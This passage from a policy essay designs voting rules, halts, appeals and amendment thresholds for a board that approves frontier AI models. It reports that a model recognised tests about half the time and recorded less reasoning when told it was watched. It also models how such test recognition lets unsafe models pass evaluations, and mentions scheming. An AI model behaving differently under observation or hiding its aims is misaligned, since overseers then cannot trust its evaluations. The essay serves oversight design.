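| Three rivals and three independents approve, two independents object | Passes by simple majority and under the two-part rule | Passes by simple majority only |
| Five independents approve, three rivals stay away, the quorum is six | No decision under any rule | Passes under all three rules, if the charter lowers the quorum to five or less |

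Under a simple majority, rivals who expect to lose can do better by staying away, as in the earlier quorum example. Letting only independents vote prevents this, but it also turns the two-part rule into a plain two-thirds rule, which requires four of the five votes. A model backed by three independents and every rival passes under the two-part rule on the mixed board but fails when the rivals lose their votes.

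Requiring a majority of independents adds nothing when all eight members vote, because at most three of the six yes votes can come from developers and at least three must come from independents. The requirement matters only when attendance is low and the charter counts votes cast. If three rival developers and three independents are present, four votes make two thirds. Without the requirement, the rivals would then need only one independent to join them.

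The next table uses the same invented members, who each approve 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Each cell shows the share of safe models the board approves, followed by the share of unsafe ones.

| Rule | Rivals judge honestly | Rivals always object | Rivals always approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of eight | 94.4% / 5.8% | 32.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 47.2% |
| Two-part rule | 79.7% / 1.1% | 0% / 0% | 94.2% / 16.3% |
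| Unanimity of eight | 16.8% / 0.007% | 0% / 0% | 32.8% / 0.2% |
| Three of five independents | 94.2% / 16.3% | no change | no change |
| Four of five independents | 73.7% / 3.1% | no change | no change |

If rivals vote honestly, a simple majority of eight approves about as many safe models as three of five independents would, but only about a third as many unsafe ones. If they vote for commercial reasons, the same rule can approve anywhere from 0.2% to 47% of unsafe models. The charter's drafters can't know in advance whether rivals will vote honestly or commercially.

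Adding independent members would recover the lost accuracy. A board of nine independent members that requires six votes for approval would approve 91.4% of safe models and 2.5% of unsafe ones. This assumes the board can find nine qualified people without conflicts of interest and give them the applicant's evidence. Developers would probably object to paying for a board on which they can't vote.

### A different majority for each step

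If the board can't find nine such people, a panel of five can still use different thresholds for different steps. With the invented members and odds of 9 to 1 that an application is safe, three votes to approve are enough if a false approval is up to about 14 times as bad as a false refusal. Four votes are enough for a ratio of up to about 130, and five for up to about 1,200. Steps that a developer can undo have ratios at the low end, because somebody can correct a false approval before it does its full damage.

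| Approval point | Suggested rule for a panel of five independents |
|---|---|
| Starting a large run | Three votes |
| Continuing the run | No new vote, but two members can halt it for 14 days |
| Using the model internally | Four votes, with earlier access for safety and security work |
| Releasing it through a service | Three votes for a small trial, four for general release |
| Publishing the weights | Four votes on each of two occasions, with new evidence for the second |

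The three-vote rule for starting a run depends on the board being able to inspect the run and halt it later. Without those powers, four votes would be safer. Some developers would say that a model can't hurt anybody before it exists. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing progress could deprive society of new cures and other large benefits, although they want the government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Lifland would object for the opposite reason, because he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and to resume slowly only if negotiations with China fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

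The four-vote rule for internal use is based on the assumption that a model can do serious harm while still inside a company, if someone steals it or it helps build a successor that nobody understands. Developers would dislike leaving their best research tool unused while competitors outside the board kept using theirs. Letting developers use the model for safety and security work would reduce this disadvantage and might help them produce the evidence the panel wants.

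Small companies that need revenue would object most to waiting, which is one reason to make the limited trial easier to approve. For releases through a service, the rule assumes that the developer will notice trouble quickly and switch the model off. That assumption fails if a single use could cause a catastrophe, for example by giving someone a workable recipe for a virus. In that case, the panel should require four votes even for a trial.

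Publishing weights needs the strictest rule, and two separate votes of four out of five would work better than unanimity. The two votes would approve 54% of safe models and 0.09% of unsafe ones, while unanimity among the five members would approve 33% and 0.24%. This result depends on the members judging afresh the second time. A second vote a week later on the same evidence would repeat the first. To gather new evidence between the votes, the developer could run the model as a service for several months, and a different team could then test modified copies of it.

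Developers of open models would object to that wait. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That argument has some force for software faults, which defenders can find and fix faster with good tools, but less for biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to distribute than files. A more practical objection is that an American board may have no power over Zhipu. If equally capable weights are already available elsewhere, blocking the release of another set protects nobody, so the panel should judge how much danger publication would add.

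### Halting a run for two weeks

If a training run needed a fresh vote every few weeks to continue, any deadlock could stop it. The charter could instead let a run continue once started unless members halt it, and make a short halt easier to order than a long one. Similarly, an American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days, but a longer injunction requires notice and a chance to respond.

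Suppose any two of the five independent members can halt a training run for 14 days, and any three can extend the halt by another 60. If members call for a halt whenever they would have voted no, at least two will do so for 97% of unsafe runs and 26% of safe ones. Requiring three members to start a halt would lower those figures to 84% and 6%. The two-member rule therefore halts 13 more of every 100 unsafe runs and about 20 more of every 100 safe ones.

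The value of that exchange depends on what happens during the two weeks. If a new test lets all five members judge again independently, only 1.5% of safe runs would face the longer halt, while 81% of unsafe runs would stay stopped. If nobody runs a test, the halt only delays the developer by two weeks. The members who order a halt should therefore have to name the test they want, and the board should have the money and staff to run it immediately.

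Safe runs would lose only about four days each on average, but the loss would be large for a developer whose run was halted. If a run used $10 million of computing a day, one halt would waste up to $140 million, though less if the developer could use the machines for something else. Developers would object that two people shouldn't have that power. The charter could allow only one short halt for each new piece of evidence, because otherwise the same two members could renew it forever. Unlike the limited vetoes discussed earlier, this halt requires a second person to agree from the start.

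The halt should cover risky activities as well as the training run itself. When an agent has reached the internet, the urgent step is to cut its connection. Staff should be able to order that without a vote and tell board members afterwards.

### Conditions and deadlines

Members can also approve a step with conditions. For example, they could let a run continue up to a fixed amount of computing, then require the developer to test the partly trained model. The run would continue automatically if the results stayed below agreed limits. Otherwise, it would stop until members voted.

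Conditions work only if somebody can check them. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety, alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as such research. A board that imposed the same condition would need to define the exemption and have an evaluator inside the company check how employees used the model. The board should choose and pay that evaluator. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators can face undue pressure when the company sets them up or hires them.

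Conditional approval can also make agreement too easy. A member with serious doubts might vote yes in return for a monthly report that does nothing to resolve them. Each condition should state the danger it addresses and what happens if the developer breaks it, such as automatic suspension of the approval.

The board would have to work quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If four developers each released models that often, the board would receive about 30 release applications a year, or one every 12 days. Requiring approval for internal use as well would double the number of applications. A developer would have a newer model ready before a 90-day review ended.

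The only realistic option is to review fewer models in depth. Developers could release minor updates after giving notice and passing standard tests, and could release fixes for urgent security faults immediately. The board would hold full votes on new large training runs and on models with significantly greater capabilities, and would have perhaps 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application. The charter would still need a default outcome for missed deadlines. Staff would need to be able to recognise a significant improvement, and developers would have a reason to describe large changes as minor. Random inspections of updates described as minor would discourage this.

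### Confidential evidence

To meet these deadlines, evaluators need to be inside the company before the application arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but Zvi writes that they get less access than an employee would, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also accuses Anthropic of preparing one safety document for California's AI law and relying on another for its own decisions.

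The board could ask for the same documents that the company's executives used when they decided to go ahead. If the applicant withheld something important, staff would treat the application as incomplete and the review period wouldn't start. Evaluators could inspect the most sensitive material, such as training methods, on the company's premises and answer the members' questions without giving them copies. The members would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which would be less risky if two evaluators wrote separate reports.

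Employees may know about problems that the application leaves out. In October OpenAI fired three researchers, who said that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. A charter could prevent such disputes by naming someone on the board's staff to whom employees may send confidential safety evidence, and by forbidding member companies from punishing employees who do so. Companies would worry about leaks, so the board would need penalties for staff who passed the evidence on.

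### Appeals change the error rates

An appeal gives refused applicants another chance, including those with unsafe models. Suppose a second panel of five hears every refused application from the beginning, also needs four votes, and judges independently. The share of safe models that eventually win approval rises from 74% to 93%, but the share of unsafe ones rises from 3.1% to 6.1%.

That is an acceptable drawback for releases that a company can withdraw. When a developer wants to publish weights, the appeal panel should consider only new evidence, bias or a serious procedural mistake. Developers of open models would call this unfair, and it would be unfair to the developers of some safe models.

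Someone should also be able to appeal an approval. The applicant has no reason to, and the public may not know enough, so the charter could let any two members or the board's chief evaluator ask for a review. Weights should stay unpublished for 14 days after the second vote to leave time for an appeal, which would be useless after publication.

### Fixed tests instead of votes

Fixed criteria would avoid many of these problems. If a model passed a published set of tests, staff would approve it without a vote from rivals or anyone else. Developers could also plan ahead. Companies already use similar criteria internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. All those it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.

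OpenAI's proposed thresholds show how hard it would be for all developers to share such criteria. The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold.

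Models that recognise tests are a worse problem. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra recognised it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours argues for outside limits on AI companies in that piece, but test recognition would weaken any approval process, including a vote.

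Suppose safe models always pass a test and unsafe ones pass it 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by ten. If unsafe models recognise half of all tests, behave well whenever they do, and otherwise still pass 10% of the time, they pass 55% of the time overall, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

To go from 80% to 99% confidence that a model is safe, the board needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Two independent tests of the better kind would be enough, but it would take six of the weaker kind. Those six probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. The forum essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that an 80% chance of safety from scheming, in which an AI hides aims that its developers wouldn't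 accept, may be much easier to reach than great confidence.

Voting doesn't make weak tests stronger, but members can notice that a test has stopped working, while a fixed rule keeps approving models until somebody changes it. Lifland also thinks contested judgements about blocking models are unavoidable for now, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. His group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety. A cap would slow development without anyone having to decide whether a particular model was safe.

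The best compromise is to give fixed tests more power to stop a model than to approve one. A failed test would hold the model until the panel voted. A pass would be enough for a minor update, but a model with significantly greater capabilities would also need a vote. This assumes that wrongly approving a model is worse than wrongly stopping one, which is true for most of the dangers that would justify a board. Developers would complain about needing both a pass and a vote, and they would have a good case if the panel regularly refused, without explanation, models that had passed every test.

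The tests would also need frequent revision. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. Under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and must disclose the evidence, which public bodies then verify. A board could use evidence from this process to update its tests, perhaps every six months.

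### Who may change the thresholds?

These thresholds would mean little if members could easily change them. Suppose publishing weights takes four votes out of five, but amending the charter takes only three. Three members who want to approve a release could then lower the threshold to three and approve it themselves.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this problem in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, people differ in how often they expect to want change, so they prefer different voting rules. A set of rules is self-stable if the group wouldn't vote to replace it under the amendment rule in that set. Barberà and Jackson found that for many groups no single threshold is self-stable when it governs both ordinary decisions and amendments. If the amendment threshold can be different, a self-stable combination always exists.

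Suppose the panel needs three votes to approve the start of a training run. Three cautious members would prefer a threshold of four, and the other two are content with three. If three votes can also amend the charter, the cautious members will raise the threshold, so the original rule isn't self-stable. The three-vote rule stays in place if amendments need four votes, because the cautious members are one vote short.

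Barberà and Jackson's model is about rules that last, which can include bad ones. Its voters have no correct answer to find, so it fits disagreements about how cautious to be better than disagreements about a test result. If the board's thresholds turned out to be too low, it would need a way to raise them when only three members wanted to. The charter could let three of the five independents raise a threshold for six months, after which the change would lapse unless four agreed to keep it.

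Permanently lowering a threshold should require the votes of four of the five independent members and the consent of a public authority or another outside body. The lower threshold should apply only to applications filed at least six months later. At Anthropic's autumn pace, six months covers nearly four releases, so members would find it harder to change a rule for the sake of a particular model. Developers should be able to propose amendments and argue for them in public, but they shouldn't vote on the thresholds for their own models. Developers would object that they might join under one set of rules and later face stricter ones. A right to leave after a year's notice would partly address this objection, although the developer most likely to use it is probably the one whose models most need review.
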